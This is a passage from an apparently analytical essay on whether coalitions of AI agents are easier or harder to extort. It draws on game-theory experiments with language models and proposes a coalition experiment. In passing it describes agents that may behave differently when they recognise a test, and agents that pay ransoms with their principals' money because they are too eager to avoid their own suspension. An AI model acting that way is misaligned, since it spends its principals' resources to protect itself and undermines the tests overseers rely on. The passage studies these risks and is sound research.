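Copies can also make a refusal more reliable. In the earlier example, twenty independent agents could each release the common fund, and each was 98% likely to be bound to refuse, which left a 33% chance that at least one would pay. If the agents are exact copies, that chance falls to 2%, because they are either all bound or all free. If all twenty must approve a payment, however, independent agents refuse more reliably than copies.

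Agents bought from different companies may still make the same mistakes. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more alike in their errors than two weak models from the same company. Neither result concerns threats, but a coalition should test whether its agents fail in the same way before relying on their variety.

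### Would copies refuse together?

Without a shared rule, copies will refuse for the good of the group only if each treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reason this way. Nine models played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which they were told how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%.

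Six of the models always betrayed the other player at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They began cooperating every time somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, and went back to betraying as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. The researchers took only ten samples of each decision, so the percentages are rough.

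Many models treated the similarity score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise betray them. In Clifton's version of the game, a cooperator loses 1 if the other player cooperates and 3 if it betrays. If the chance of a matching choice is s, a player who cooperates expects to lose

s × 1 + (1 − s) × 3 = 3 − 2s.

A player who betrays loses 2 either way, so cooperating is better when s is above one half. A model that reasons this way could refuse to pay a ransom because it expects its copies to refuse too.

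Kundu and colleagues found cooperation much harder with more than two players. If each of nine other agents independently has a 90% chance of following an agent's lead, the chance that all nine do so is 39%. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise, so an extorter might be able to break up a coalition by falsely telling its members that they have little in common. The coalition would do better to give every copy a written rule than to hope that each one works out the rule on its own.

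### Can outsiders check a refusal?

A coalition of AI agents could show outsiders some of its agents' code, instructions and training records, whereas a government can't show kidnappers what its prime minister is thinking. Language models can already use such information. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that read an opponent's program before acting and adapted to what they found.

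Even partial access may help. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studied simple programs that receive incomplete information about one another, such as an agent that knows only which company made its opponent. In its Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation. But the landowner and the coalition are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the result doesn't show that inspection would stop her.

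A coalition could also let outsiders test a copy of its agent. Suppose the landowner sends the copy mock demands and it refuses them all. With a fund of $10,000, she breaks even if the agent pays 24% of the time. An agent that paid that often would refuse eleven independent demands in a row only about 5% of the time, so eleven refusals should do much to deter her. With a fund of $100,000, she breaks even at about 2.5% and would need to see roughly 120 refusals to be equally convinced. Pooling more money therefore makes it harder to prove that the agent will refuse, but 120 tests might take only minutes.

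The tests have two weaknesses. An agent may notice that a demand is a test and respond differently to a real one, which Smith and colleagues did not control for in their experiments. A gang with unlimited tests on a copy can also search for a message that makes it give in. Instead of letting the gang run the tests, the coalition could use an auditor whom both sides trust. The auditor would publish only the results and a way to check that the members use the version it tested.

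### The agent and its principal

When an agent pays a ransom, it usually spends its principal's money. This matters most when the threat is against the agent itself. In the scheduling experiment, the coercing agent could report its target for misconduct, which might get the target suspended. Suppose a suspension would cost the target's principal $2 in delays, and a gang demands $8 to prevent it. The principal would refuse, but an agent that put too much weight on finishing its work might pay.

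If the agents in a coalition are all copies of a model that is too eager to avoid suspension, they could give the coalition a shared stake that none of its principals has. A gang could then use the same threat on every agent, even if the principals have nothing in common. Principals could guard against this by telling their agents to ignore threats against the agents themselves, then testing whether they do.

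An agent may also refuse to pay when its principals would rather pay. The landowner could then ask the principals to overrule it. The principals face the same time inconsistency as a government whose citizen is held captive.

Suppose the agent refuses 98% of demands, but the principals overrule 30% of its refusals. The chance of payment is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30 = 31%,

which is above the landowner's break-even probability of 24%. To deter her, the principals would have to overrule fewer than about 22% of refusals. With a fund of $100,000, they could overrule only about one in 200. However many mock demands the agent refuses, they tell her nothing about the people who control it.

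Principals also need some power to overrule their agents, in case an agent mistakes an honest offer for a threat or follows a rule that has become disastrous. A coalition could let its members stop a payment at once but make them wait to approve one. Members would keep most of their ability to correct mistakes, without giving an extorter a quick way around an agent's refusal to pay.

### An experiment on coalitions

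None of these experiments varies whether the targets share values or funds. Smith's agents each acted for one user, Payne's models led rival countries, and Oesterheld's scenarios involved one target at a time. Kundu and Ballestero studied agents that resemble one another, but those agents faced no threats. The results can help a coalition choose and train its agents, but they can't show whether forming a coalition makes extortion more or less likely.

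An experiment could test whether pooling around shared values makes AI coalitions easier to extort. It would use ten agents, each acting for a different principal and holding 10 units of money. Another player can threaten something the agents value, choosing whom to threaten and how much to demand. It spends 2 units to prepare a threat and 1 more if it carries the threat out.

The researchers would vary each kind of pooling separately:

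| Feature | Without pooling | With pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | Each agent values a different marsh at 10 units | All ten value the same marsh at 10 units each |
| Money | Ten separate accounts | One account holding 100 units |
| Decision | Each agent decides about its own payments | The agents vote, and the result binds all of them |

This gives eight combinations, or sixteen when each is run with and without a published refusal rule. A threatener that can collect at most 10 units breaks even if the chance of payment is 27%, while one that can collect 100 breaks even at 3%. Since both figures are below 100%, a threat can be profitable with or without pooling, and the result depends on how the agents behave.

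If pooling makes the agents a richer target, threats should be most common when they share both a marsh and an account. If acting together protects them, binding votes should reduce threats, especially when the threatener could otherwise approach the agents one by one. If their exposure to threats depends mainly on their commitments, the published rule should affect threats more than any kind of pooling does, and a shared account should add little danger once the rule is in place.

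The researchers should record the number of threats, the ransoms and the harm separately. They would also need to let the agents buy something valuable together, so that the experiment measures the benefits of pooling as well as its dangers. Forty-eight games of each kind, or 768 in all, would give about an 80% chance of detecting a feature that raises the share of games with a threat from 50% to 60%. They would need many more games to detect that a refusal rule changes the effect of a shared account.

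The two Claude models in Smith's study hardly ever made threats, even when told to. Using a simple program that learns which threats are profitable as the threatener would avoid this problem. The program should play many games against the same kind of group so that it can learn that the group will actually refuse to give in. The researchers could also compare ten copies of one model with ten different models, and let human principals with real money at stake overrule their agents in some games.
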